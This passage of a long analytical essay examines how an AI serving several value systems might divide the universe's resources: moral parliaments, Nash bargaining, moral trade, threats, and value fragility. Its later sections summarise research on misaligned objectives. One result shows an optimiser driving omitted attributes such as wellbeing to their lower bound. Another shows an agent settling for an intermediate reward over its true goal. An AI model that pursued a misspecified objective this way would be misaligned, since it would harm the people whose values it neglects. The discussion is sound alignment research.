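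Mau had invoked a moral parliament in their exchange, and Stein-Perlman objected that in the original version of the parliament, the agent does whatever wins a majority, so a tenth of the delegates would not get a tenth of the resources. Mau accepted this. Stein-Perlman is right about the final vote, except that an option needs only the most votes, not a majority, and nothing in the procedure allots resources by seats. But he leaves out the bargaining. In Bostrom's example, a person has 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism, the view that one should serve only one's own interests. The utilitarian delegates give way on other issues to win the one that matters most to them, so the person lives selfishly but donates part of their income to research on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term prospects.

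Whether a tenth of the delegates could win a tenth of the universe depends on what the others want. Suppose the other 90% represent a rival value system that is also linear in resources. To a linear delegate, a 10% chance of everything is worth as much as a guaranteed tenth. A 90/10 split is therefore no better for either side than the lottery they expect, so the delegates may as well vote for their own favourites. The majority then gets everything, as Stein-Perlman said.

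Now suppose the other 90% of delegates represent a satiable value system, whose utility from a share y of resources is 1 − e^(−y/0.01). The lottery offers them a 90% chance of full satisfaction. A guaranteed 2.3% of the resources would give them the same expected utility. Any deal that gives them more than 2.3% and the utilitarians more than 10% is better for both sides than the lottery. The utilitarians could end up with anything between 10% and 97.7%, and Bostrom's description does not determine where in that range the delegates would settle.

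Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the idea further in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. The delegates believe that votes are decided by a rule the paper calls proportional chances voting. In the main example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence in a theory on which only human welfare counts, 30% in one that includes pigs but not clams, 10% in one that includes all animals, and 20% in one that forbids pork. Pork pie is the first choice of the largest group of delegates, and linguine with clams is the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would choose lentil curry, to which no delegate strongly objects. The example doesn't include enough numbers to calculate the outcome, so they base this judgment on which delegates would have reason to negotiate with each other.

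They also describe two weaknesses. First, if three equally weighted theories rank three options in a cycle, the parliament prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Second, the outcome depends on how many decisions the parliament takes in one session. Delegates who can trade votes across many decisions get more of what they care about, but nobody could work out the result of a session that covered every choice in a lifetime. A single division of the reachable universe would come fairly close to such a session, so the procedure may suit that division better than it suits Kira's dinner.

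Actual majority voting lacks the pretended lottery that would protect minorities. Forethought points out that a majority could ban goods it cares little about but a minority values highly. Such a ban might prevent utilitarians from creating the kinds of mind that produce the most wellbeing.

### Nash bargaining and its fallback point

Bargaining theory can pick one deal out of the range. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a rule that goes back to the mathematician John Nash. For two theories, the agent chooses the option that maximises

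(u_1 − d_1)^(p_1) × (u_2 − d_2)^(p_2)

Here u_i is the option's utility on theory i, d_i is the fallback point's utility on the same theory, and p_i is the theory's weight. Only options at least as good as the fallback point on both theories are eligible.

With equal weights, this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) sets them out. Rescaling a party's utility function must not change the result. No available alternative may be better for one party and at least as good for the rest. Parties with the same utility function and the same fallback must do equally well. Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen must not change their choice.

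The first axiom removes the scale problem of weighted sums. Multiplying all of one party's utilities by ten also multiplies the product by ten for every option, so the same option still has the largest product. A delegate therefore can't gain influence by insisting that the stakes are astronomical.

If both parties would get nothing without an agreement, the Nash rule is the same as Garrabrant's weighted geometric average, so two linear value systems get shares equal to their weights. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the Nash rule treats this split as no better than a lottery that gives one of them everything, with chances equal to their weights. They doubt that people drawn to splitting a donation between two causes would be just as content to toss a weighted coin for all of it.

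Their other main objection is that the outcome depends on whether choices are bargained over separately or together. In their example, Jenny has equal credence in utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give a million dollars either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to local homeless people. Utilitarianism mildly favours killing the one and strongly favours the work on extinction. The common-sense theory mildly favours helping the homeless people and strongly opposes the killing. If Jenny applies the bargaining rule to each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each, which has an average value of 0 on both theories, using the paper's numbers. If she applies it to both choices together, she lets the two die and gives the money to extinction work, which is worth 9 out of a possible 10 on each theory. An AI that bargained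 over one galaxy at a time could similarly miss deals that benefit every side.

Because of these problems, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a weighted sum. The published version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves 2024), treats the comparison as an open question.

When theories "bargain" inside one agent, somebody has to choose the fallback point, which is the outcome if they fail to agree, because it isn't a matter of fact as it is when people bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the worst available result for each theory, a lottery that gives each theory a chance of dictating the choice equal to its credence, and doing nothing.

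### Owning a share

*The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd's report from a 2022 fellowship at the Happier Lives Institute, treats each moral theory as the owner of a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The owners can use their shares as they like or trade with one another. Plant (2022) described a similar internal bargain in *Wheeling and dealing*.

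Lloyd gives the example of a banker with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours future generations. Lloyd finds it intuitive that she should split her donations 60/40. If both theories are linear, the Nash rule gives the same split, at least with some of the fallback points above. But suppose the health theory is risk-averse, so that spending a fraction h of her donations on health is worth √h on that theory. With the worst result for each theory as the fallback, the rule maximises (√h)^0.6 × (1 − h)^0.4, which peaks at h = 3/7. Because its returns diminish, the health theory gets only 43% of the money, compared with the 60% that property rights would guarantee it.

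Kaczmarek and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their fallback point is the outcome in which each theory's representative spends its own share as it sees fit, and they use the Nash rule to choose among the improvements on that outcome.

In one example, a donor is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that bringing people into existence is bad. The utilitarian representative would fund fertility treatment and the anti-natalist one contraception. Each scores its own favourite at 10, the other's favourite at −10, and bed nets against malaria at 3. If each spends half of the money on its favourite, the effects cancel out and both score 0, so dividing resources proportionally without trade can waste all of them. If they put everything into bed nets, both score 3, so they agree to do that.

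### Alice, Bob and the talks that fail

Mau hopes that satiable parties would leave utilitarians most of the universe, while Stein-Perlman warns that those parties may insist on half. The Nash rule supports either view, depending on what each party gets if they fail to agree. In Stein-Perlman's example, Alice is scope-sensitive and Bob isn't.

Let Alice's utility be x, her share of the universe. Bob gets the rest, and his utility is 1 − e^(−(1−x)/0.01), so he is 99% satisfied with less than a twentieth of the universe. Both have equal weight. If the talks fail, both get nothing. The Nash rule maximises

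x × (1 − e^(−(1−x)/0.01))

Giving Bob a little more of the universe helps as long as it raises his utility by a larger percentage than it lowers Alice's. The two percentages are equal when Bob has about 4.6% and Alice has 95.4%.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the main alternative to Nash's, gives a similar answer. It gives each party the same fraction of the most that party could have gained. It replaces Nash's fourth axiom with a monotonicity axiom, which says roughly that a party must not end up worse off when better options become available to it. Alice could gain at most 1, and Bob could gain nearly 1. The rule therefore requires x = 1 − e^(−(1−x)/0.01), which gives Bob about 3.4%.

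Now suppose that Alice and Bob each own half of the universe and keep it if the talks fail. Bob's utility is already within 10^-21 of its maximum. Any deal that gives Alice more galaxies leaves him with fewer, and she can offer him nothing he wants in return, so he keeps his half.

The table adds a third fallback, a lottery for the whole universe, and also shows what happens if Bob has 90% of the weight.

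| If the talks fail | Bob's share with half the weight | Bob's share with 90% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both get nothing | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| A lottery gives one of them everything, with chances equal to their weights | 4.5% | 8.9% |
| Each keeps a share equal to their weight | 50% | 90% |

A utilitarian with a tenth of the weight does badly in the bottom right entry of the table and very well in the two entries above it. A moral parliament resembles the lottery row, since its delegates expect a lottery if they don't reach a deal. If they settled on the Nash solution, utilitarianism would get 91% of the universe with a tenth of the seats. Under property rights, shown in the last row, it would get a tenth of the universe. Someone who hopes for a partly utilitarian AI should therefore consider the fallback point at least as carefully as the number of seats, so long as the other parties are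 satiable. With two linear parties, the Nash rule gives each a share equal to its weight under all three fallbacks.

Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a smaller standoff like Bob's. George has saved a few thousand dollars for a car and could save a child's life with the money instead. His utilitarian representative argues for donating it. His common-sense representative considers both choices permissible but has no reason to give up its share, since the utilitarian one has nothing to offer in return. Kaczmarek and colleagues count this as a merit of their theory, because a small credence in a demanding morality does not oblige George to give everything away. In the cosmic case, the same feature leaves nearly half of the universe with someone who has little desire for it.

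Bob could easily be persuaded to trade, though. Giving up half of his galaxies would lower his utility by only about one part in a hundred billion, so he would trade them for almost anything else he values. Stein-Perlman himself mentioned trades that would give scope-insensitive agents more security and scope-sensitive ones more resources. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an accident destroys everything Bob owns, and Alice can promise to replace it out of her own share. Without a deal, Bob's expected utility is 0.99. If both sides can trust the contract, then under the Nash rule Bob would give Alice most of his half in return for this insurance and keep about 8.4% of the universe.

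### Moral trade

Real people can make trades like these, as well as imaginary representatives. Kaczmarek and colleagues credit the philosopher Toby Ord with the name "moral trade" for deals in which people with different moral views coordinate for mutual benefit. In one of Forethought's examples, a person who cares a lot about recycling stops littering in exchange for a person who cares a lot about litter starting to recycle, and both think the world is better as a result.

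Forethought expects groups to still have several reasons to trade even in a technologically mature civilisation. Some might want star systems with habitable rocky planets or particularly beautiful regions to preserve, and others might place special value on the Solar System. Utilitarians can create wellbeing almost anywhere, so they lose little by giving up such places. In Forethought's example, most people hold fairly ordinary ethical views and a smaller group endorses total utilitarianism. The majority turns the Milky Way into the society it wants, the utilitarians take all the other accessible galaxies, and each group gets a future close to the best possible by its own standards.

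Differences over timing work in a similar way. A group that wants benefits for people alive now can take its resources early and accept a smaller total, while a group that doesn't mind waiting takes more of them later. Groups also differ in their attitudes to risk, and some risks will remain even for a very advanced society, which may not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A risk-neutral utilitarian could give up a few safe galaxies in exchange for many of these uncertain ones.

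Advanced AI might also remove today's obstacles to such trades. Forethought suggests that superintelligence could make contracts that nobody can break, and that AI delegates would have plenty of time to search for deals that benefit all sides.

### Hybrid goods and linear rivals

Two value systems can sometimes share resources instead of dividing them, if both highly value the same use. Such a use is called a hybrid good. In Forethought's example, hedonists, who care only about bliss, and others who care mainly about wisdom might build one society of beings that are both very blissful and very wise.

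Two linear value systems can either divide the universe or devote all of it to a hybrid that both value. Let a be the hybrid's value on the first view, as a fraction of the best possible use of the same resources, and b its value on the second. If they divide the universe, their scores add up to 1, whatever the shares. If they choose the hybrid, their scores add up to a + b, so both can come out ahead only if a + b is greater than 1. For example, a blissful and wise society that scores 0.8 on each view gives each side 0.8, compared with 0.5 from an equal split. A hybrid that scores 0.4 on each view is worse for both sides than an equal split.

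Forethought thinks most pairs of linear views are in the second position. If each view has a very specific way to produce value most efficiently, a compromise design will probably be poor on both, so each side does better to keep its own resources. Similar values can even make a deal harder. Two groups that value worship but have different gods cannot worship both at once, and either would find it easier to trade with an environmentalist. The same might hold for two utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are best.

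So trade helps utilitarians most when the other parties have satiable values. When the other parties' values are linear and no hybrid good is available, utilitarians end up with about as much as they started with. Forethought is therefore uncertain whether the future would be mostly great if the correct moral view has no upper limit on value, even where trade works well.

### When the bargain takes place

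A party that is satiable now can become linear as it gets richer. Forethought notes that many people today would get most of what they want from a Nash bargain just by securing goods with steeply diminishing returns, but would be harder to satisfy once they were very rich.

Suppose Bob also has a weak linear preference, which adds 0.1 to his utility if he owns the whole universe and proportionally less if he owns part of it. If he and Alice bargain at the start, and both get nothing if they fail to agree, the extra preference hardly matters and he takes 4.7%. Suppose instead that they wait until Bob securely owns a tenth of the universe and then bargain over the rest, which goes unused if they fail to agree. His other desires are already satisfied, so he now bargains like a linear party and takes half of what remains. Although his utility function has not changed, he ends up with 55% of the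 universe and Alice with 45%, so with these numbers she does better to bargain at the start.

An early bargain has its own risks, because people would have to commit before they have thought much about what they want. Utilitarians might also have less power then than later. Forethought stresses that the outcome depends on how power is distributed among the parties, which can change over time.

### Parties who disagree about the facts

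Differences in belief allow another kind of trade, one that parties with linear goals can make. Suppose Alice and Carol both have linear goals and equal weight. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that aliens have not occupied the distant galaxies, and Carol thinks there is a 90% chance that they have. For simplicity, assume the amount of resources they can use is the same in either case. They could agree that Alice gets everything if the galaxies are unoccupied and Carol gets everything if they are occupied. Each expects 90% of the resources from this bet, compared with 50% from an equal split.

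Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, studied an AI that serves parties with different beliefs. He proved that if no other policy would be better for one party and no worse for the others, each judging by their own beliefs, the AI must give increasing weight to the parties whose beliefs best predict its observations. In the example, an efficient plan maximises a weighted sum of the value Alice expects and the value Carol expects. In that sum, each party's value after a possible observation is multiplied by the probability they gave that observation. After the AI finds the galaxies empty, Alice's effective weight is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 and Carol's is 0.5 × 0.1, a ratio of nine to one. If their goals are linear, even a much smaller difference would give Alice everything.

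The weights the parties agree on at the start therefore don't predict where such an AI ends up. A utilitarian who bets on a mistaken belief could lose their entire share. A neutral observer who thinks both outcomes equally likely would still expect each side to get half, so to that observer the bet creates no value. Such bets may also become rarer. Forethought expects superintelligent advice to bring people's predictions closer together, which would remove one reason to trade.

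### Threats

A party can also improve its bargaining position by making the fallback point worse for the others. In Forethought's example, someone who doesn't care about animals threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. If the animal lover agrees, the resources go to something they consider worthless, and if they refuse and the other person carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, the animal lover would have preferred never to have met this person.

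Under the Nash rule, a credible threat lowers the victim's fallback utility. Let Alice and Carol again have linear goals and equal weight, this time with the same beliefs, and let both get nothing if the talks fail. Without threats, they split the universe equally. If Carol can commit herself, without setting back her own goals, to creating suffering half as bad as a universe of happiness would be good, Alice's fallback drops from 0 to −0.5 and her share from 50% to 25%. If the threatened suffering is twice as bad, Alice gets nothing. This larger threat would raise Bob's share only from 4.6% to 5.3% if he made it, because he has little use for extra resources.

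All this assumes that the parties reach a deal and nobody carries out a threat. Under the Nash rule, the parties always agree, but real parties might misjudge each other or carry out threats to protect their reputation. Suppose Alice has half of the universe and uses it perfectly, and somebody uses 1% of the universe to create suffering to punish her. If suffering takes as many resources to produce as happiness, the total utilitarian value falls only from 0.5 to 0.49. If suffering takes one-fiftieth of the resources, the total falls to zero.

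The damage from executed threats also depends on the moral view. Forethought argues that on views that give more weight to suffering than to happiness, threats that use only a small fraction of all resources could destroy most of the value of the future. It finds that most of the views it examined are sensitive to such threats, and concludes that people should try hard to prevent them, even if this requires some sacrifice. It also suspects that people with the correct moral view would be less willing than others to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat. A legal system that reliably prevented threats would help, but Forethought isn't confident that all parties would agree to one or that it would last. Forethought says it has not studied the problem in depth, and very little public research exists, partly because writing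 about threats might make them more likely.

### Which compromises people endorse

If designers want an AI to divide resources in a way people accept, it matters whether people's ideas of a good compromise resemble any of these rules. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested this by comparing the Nash product with a simple sum of utilities.

Participants recruited online imagined that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals that would affect three groups differently. The proposals might shorten the wait for an appointment, reduce travel time, lengthen lives or lower the cost of a medical visit. Participants chose the "best compromise", some with the help of charts. In one scenario with groups of equal size, one proposal saves two groups $101 each per visit and the third $1, while another saves all three groups $51 each. The first has the larger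 sum of savings (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

The two rules usually recommend the same proposal. When Moore and colleagues allowed only the values 1, 51 and 101, the rules disagreed in 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios. With values drawn at random between 1 and 101, they disagreed about 17% of the time. When the rules disagreed, participants strongly preferred the proposal with the larger product. Language models, including GPT-4, made choices that differed from people's in important ways. Those models are now several generations old, but the finding is a reason to check how an AI compromises before asking it to do so on people's behalf.

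It is harder to say what the participants would think of Alice and Bob. The word "compromise" may have nudged them towards equal outcomes, and they judged savings of only a few dollars or minutes. They also saw what each group would gain, but not the resources used to produce it. The Nash solution gives Alice 95% of her maximum possible satisfaction and Bob 99% of his, but it gives her about twenty times as many galaxies. People who approve of the nearly equal satisfaction might well object to the unequal split of galaxies.

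## The argument that pursuing other goals leaves almost no utilitarian value

A bargain can determine how many galaxies utilitarians get, but the utilitarian value of the outcome also depends on what everyone does with their galaxies. Stein-Perlman told Mau that resources used for other goals produce about zero utility, and linked to a short forum note where he had argued this.

The note assumes that value is roughly linear in resources once technology is mature. A future can then reach a substantial share of the best possible value only if someone uses a substantial fraction of the available resources at a substantial fraction of the best possible efficiency. Many ambitious agents would want the galaxies whatever their goals, but Stein-Perlman thinks hardly any would happen to use them efficiently for wellbeing. As technology improves, he expects efficient ways of making one thing to yield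 very little of almost anything else. For example, an LED turns more of its electricity into light, and less into heat, than a filament bulb does.

He concludes that unless somebody optimises for the good, the value of the future will almost certainly lie between −1% and 1% of the optimum. He rules out large negative values because he cannot picture anyone optimising for what is bad, although threats that are carried out could cause great suffering that nobody wanted for its own sake. He calls the central step a strong intuition and admits that he is partly arguing from his failure to imagine alternatives.

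Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to share the intuition. On a linear view that adds up value region by region, some arrangement of matter must produce the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. They expect the value of different arrangements to be fat-tailed, like wealth or city sizes, with a few far above the rest. In one preliminary survey they cite, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. These ratings are weak evidence about minds that nobody has built. But if the distribution is fat-tailed, anyone who picks an arrangement for reasons other than the wellbeing it produces will probably get only a tiny fraction of the wellbeing possible.

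### Value fragility

Value fragility is the claim that a future optimised hard for values *slightly* different from one's own is worth very little by one's own standards. This is stronger than the unsurprising claim that a universe full of paperclips contains little wellbeing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for value fragility in his essay *Value is Fragile*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes its central passages in *An even deeper atheism*, an essay about who can be trusted with the future.

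Yudkowsky imagines removing one thing that people value and keeping the rest. Without boredom, people might spend eternity replaying a single optimised experience. Without a concern for contact with reality, they might all live in experience machines. Without consciousness, a civilisation might flourish with nobody in it experiencing anything. He also imagines an exact specification of worthwhile happiness, a thousand bytes long, and claims that if you begin to mutate it, the value an AI creates with it falls rapidly.

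A utilitarian will react to these cases differently from Yudkowsky. One who cares only about pleasure may be delighted with a perfect experience repeated forever, and Carlsmith reports that several of his friends hold views like this. But the loss of consciousness would destroy all utilitarian value, and a mutated definition of happiness might destroy most of it. Total utilitarianism has fewer parts to get wrong than ordinary human values, but an error in just one of them can leave a future with no utilitarian value.

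The closest thing to a general argument that Carlsmith has found is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A slightly wrong utility function can agree well with the true one about familiar options, but an extreme optimiser searches a vastly larger space, where the agreement may break down. If it does, the option that scores highest on the wrong function is, by the true function, like one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter contains no happy minds.

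Carlsmith does not think this settles the matter, because someone would still have to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also cites the AI researcher Katja Grace, who objected that Yudkowsky's deletions are quite specific examples of a slight difference. The argument would also apply to people. Classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness against suffering, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering, yet one group's ideal universe is full of bliss and the other's may be empty. Taken at face value, the argument implies that you should trust nobody else with the universe, or even yourself if a book had slightly changed your mind. Carlsmith thinks many people would create a far better universe than one full of paperclips. That is only a judgement, but it gives some reason to suspect that the argument, in this general form, proves too much.

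Suppose the wrong function is never off by more than 0.05, on a scale where the best option is worth 1. The best option then scores at least 0.95 on the wrong function, so whatever the optimiser picks also scores at least 0.95, and its true value is at least 0.90. Errors that are small everywhere therefore do little harm, however hard the AI optimises. A disaster requires the function to be badly wrong about at least one option the AI can reach. For example, a definition of happiness might fit every human and animal that has ever lived, but still count some trivial loop of computation as the happiest possible being. An AI that maximised happiness under this definition would fill its galaxies with these loops.

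### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill also model how one flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future. They treat a future's value as the product of several factors, so high scores on the other factors cannot make up for one score near zero. In total utilitarianism, the factors might include the number of minds, how long they exist and how happy they are at each moment. If there are ten factors and each is at 80% of its maximum, the future has about 11% of the maximum value (0.8^10).

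A toy model treats the value of a future as the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages only about 0.03. Even a future that beats 99.9% of the others scores just 0.48.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal. If all five factors always had the same value, perhaps because they all depended on how much one powerful agent cares about wellbeing, the average product would rise to one sixth, or about 17%. The chance of getting more than half of the maximum would rise from less than 0.1% to about 13%. Independence is a fair starting point for the futures Moorhouse and MacAskill mean to describe, in which nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome. It is a poor model of galaxies controlled by an AI that is trying to fill them with wellbeing.

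If two value systems each control half the universe, one system's indifference to happiness affects the value of only its own half. A factor that applies everywhere, such as a ban on digital minds, lowers the value of both halves.

### What happens to things an objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a precise version of the idea that an optimiser sacrifices whatever its objective omits. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and more of any attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute has a lower bound. The person gives an AI an objective that includes only some of the attributes and increases with each one included. The AI then keeps changing the world until that objective is as high as possible.

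If this process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lower bound. Suppose one were still above its bound. The AI could reduce it slightly and use the room this frees to increase an attribute that the objective does mention. That would raise the objective, so the process had not settled. The AI would do this even without any hostility towards the unmentioned attribute, because it has another use for the room.

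Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this result need not be bad in itself. Their second theorem gives conditions under which it is disastrous. For any level of utility, however low, the AI will push the person below it if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The main condition is roughly that a world pushed too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns to every attribute guarantee this, given a few technical assumptions.

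The lower bound for wellbeing is probably zero. Suffering minds need matter and energy just as happy ones do, so an AI that wanted those resources for something else would have no minds at all rather than suffering ones. If the AI's objective leaves wellbeing out, the theorem therefore predicts the near-zero future that Stein-Perlman described.

Both theorems require the objective to omit something. If wellbeing is among the AI's final goals, the proof fails, because reducing wellbeing to make room for something else now in itself lowers the objective's value. The outcome then depends on the shape of the constraint. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so any one of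 them could reach 10 if the others were zero. Suppose no amount can be negative, and the objective gives each attribute other than community wellbeing a weight of 1. The table shows how much community wellbeing results from giving it different weights, under this constraint and under one where the amounts themselves add up to at most 10.

| Weight on community wellbeing | Amount if the squares add up to 100 | Amount if the amounts add up to 10 |
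|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 5.4 | 10 |

With squares, the first bit of each attribute takes few resources, so even a small weight secures some of it. With plain amounts, giving community wellbeing a weight of 0.9 secures no more of it than leaving it out. This is the corner solution again, and interchangeable galaxies are much more like the plain amounts. If wellbeing is included in the objective, a near-zero result is no longer guaranteed, but a substantial share of the resources also requires a function with diminishing returns, a bargain, or competing goals that are easy to satisfy.

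An objective that puts a large weight on the right goal can also fail if it gives a little credit for a means to that goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the true goal earns a large reward, M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The agent can instead collect an average of M/20 by staying in an intermediate state, so it does better by staying there permanently than by reaching the true goal once in a long while. Similarly, an AI that valued wellbeing highly, but also slightly valued owning the resources for creating it, might keep collecting galaxies and never use them.

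### Optimising for something else as well

Stein-Perlman concludes that value is near zero if nobody optimises for the good. This does not imply that value is near zero if the good is only one of the things being optimised for, and Mau's divided universe is a counterexample.

Fat tails, Goodhart's law and the theorem about omitted attributes do not change this, because they concern resources that an agent uses without aiming at wellbeing, or while aiming at a faulty version of it. Half of Mau's universe goes to exactly what utilitarians want.

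Stein-Perlman's note considers agents with more than one goal. He expects an agent whose utility function has several linear terms to end up close to a corner solution, with nearly all its resources going to one goal. He allows that a grand bargain might produce a function like min(x, y), which gives no credit for more of one good without more of the other, and an agent that maximised it would divide its resources. He thinks such a bargain is unlikely, but that is a doubt about whether a split will happen, not about its value.

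### Getting the utilitarian part right

A better objection is that value fragility could apply within the utilitarian half itself, because the AI might promote the wrong version of wellbeing. If it devotes half of its resources to a version that produces only 1% as much value per unit of resources as the right one, it achieves 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5%, of the possible value.

Utilitarians already disagree enough to make this a serious worry. Some identify wellbeing with pleasant experience, others with getting what one wants, and others include goods such as knowledge and friendship. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that this disagreement makes little practical difference today, because money, health and education help on all of these accounts. It would matter much more in a civilisation that could design minds from scratch, because that civilisation could create beings in permanent bliss with no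 knowledge or friends, or beings with all their desires satisfied and hardly any pleasure.

Agreeing to maximize pleasure would not be enough either. Forethought imagines two people who both come to accept classical utilitarianism. To want the same future, they would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which sizes and types of brain or other physical structure produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. The candidates include experiences that nobody has ever had, and perhaps some that no human could have while remaining the same person. Forethought thinks that if there are no moral facts independent of people's attitudes, nothing about the experiences themselves will lead them to the same answer. It compares their chances of agreeing to those of two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. Carlsmith also worries that utilitarians might split into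 factions, each with its own recipe for the most pleasurable arrangement of matter, and that each might see the others' galaxies as little better than paperclips.

Some of these disagreements are about engineering. Once two utilitarians agree on which experience they want, a superintelligence could work out how to produce as much of it as possible. There may also be a true answer to whether a given computation is conscious, but it is not clear that any experiment could reveal it. There may be no answer to which of two alien kinds of bliss is better, beyond what each person would prefer after thinking it over. In that case, the same universe has a different value for each utilitarian. If the AI follows one person's account perfectly in half of the universe, it achieves 50% of the possible value by that person's standard, but might achieve 0.5% by another utilitarian's.

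This objection weakens Mau's position less than it first appears to. Mau guessed that an AI with several value systems would be "half as good" as a fully utilitarian one. If both had the same faulty idea of wellbeing, the fully utilitarian AI would achieve 1% of the possible value and the other 0.5%, which is still half as much. The ratio would change only if people specified wellbeing less carefully as one goal among several than as the sole goal.

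Half a per cent is also a lot in absolute terms. It falls within Stein-Perlman's near-zero range, but in a reachable universe of 20 billion galaxies it equals the value of 100 million galaxies used perfectly. By Joshc's original estimate, it is five trillion times as good as the mediocre future.

An AI that was unsure which account of wellbeing is right could divide its resources among several. Suppose there are ten accounts, equally likely to be right, and whatever is best on one is worthless on the others. If the AI devotes the utilitarian half of its resources to one account, it has a one-in-ten chance of achieving 50% of the possible value. If it divides that half equally among all ten, it achieves 5% for certain. The expected value is 5% either way, so for someone who counts only expected value, the uncertainty reduces the value tenfold under both strategies. A hybrid good would be better,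 if one exists. For example, an experience that scored 0.3 on all ten accounts would yield 15%.

### How close is close enough

The objection's strength depends on how precisely people have to convey what they mean by wellbeing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives a minimum amount of information they must convey. The paper assumes an AI that understands its environment and picks the plan whose outcome scores highest on a proxy for the designer's true preferences. It compares two kinds of ignorance. A robot with an untrained controller falls over and does no harm, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal rearranges the world to suit that goal, with much worse results. An outcome counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between the values of these two outcomes.

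To stay above the threshold, the designer must convey at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about the true preferences. D is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the threshold. The number p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might find itself in. If p is small, most safe outcomes will turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to describe a great many, about 1/p of them. For an AI that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

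Whether this is alarming depends largely on the size of p. If the threshold is 0.5 and the comparison value for an arbitrary goal is one in a million, D is about nine bits. The designer then needs at least nine billion bits, or about a gigabyte, if p is one in a billion, but the minimum falls to about nine bits if p is close to 1.

The theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so the AI cannot learn from one happy life that a similar life would also be good. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also consider a case where outcomes fall into groups of equal value. They argue that the minimum could stay just as high, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. That seems wrong for wellbeing, because if one design for a happy mind doesn't work, another probably will. A galaxy of happy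 minds is therefore far easier to attain than any exact arrangement of its atoms, and for a group this broad, p could be close to 1. A minimum of nine bits does not show that nine bits would be enough, but it means the theorem no longer proves that people would need gigabytes.

A common reply to value fragility is that nobody has to specify wellbeing piece by piece, because AI systems learn concepts from large amounts of data, and these concepts can be close enough. This is a good reply for ordinary cases, but it may fail when an AI maximises wellbeing per unit of energy. An image generator trained on photographs draws faces with noses without being told to, but a typical face is close to its training examples. Searching for the image that scores highest on a face detector may produce a pattern that no person would recognise as a face, and maximising wellbeing per unit of energy is much more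 like that search.

An AI could search less far and stick to kinds of happiness that people already know. It would lose whatever stranger minds might have added, but that loss might be acceptable. The rough check on Joshc's factor of 10^15 used ordinary human brains running on 20 watts, with no gain from better designs. An AI that used half of the universe to simulate happy human lives at that efficiency would produce about half as much wellbeing as his utopia. If the best possible minds produce a hundred times as much happiness per watt, that is 0.5% of the true maximum. This is the same share as in the faulty case above, but with far less danger of ending up with loops.

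People might also correct the AI as it goes along. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the AI leaves every attribute outside its objective unchanged, and people keep revising which attributes the objective includes, the world converges on the best feasible state, given diminishing returns and some other assumptions. Without these revisions, an AI that left wellbeing unchanged would be safe but nearly useless to a utilitarian, since the wellbeing on one planet is a negligible share of what the galaxies could hold. The revisions require people to keep control of the AI throughout and to be able to tell which changes are improvements. People could judge this fairly well for lives like their own, but they would have to rely on someone else's word about a kind of bliss that no human can experience.

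## Utilitarian value as a by-product of other goals

An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would still have to find metal, run factories and plan the settlement of other galaxies. If the minds that did this work were conscious and enjoyed it, their happiness would count in full under total utilitarianism. The half of Mau's universe that goes to another value system might therefore have an efficiency above zero, even if nobody who controls it is trying to produce wellbeing.

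In his Effective Altruism Forum post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett argues in detail for taking this possibility seriously. An unaligned AI is one that does not share human preferences. Barnett imagines a civilisation of paperclip maximisers who get conscious satisfaction from each new paperclip, and compares them to a person who wants a luxury wristwatch. Fulfilling either desire may make a conscious being happier, even if the desire does not seem very worthy in itself.

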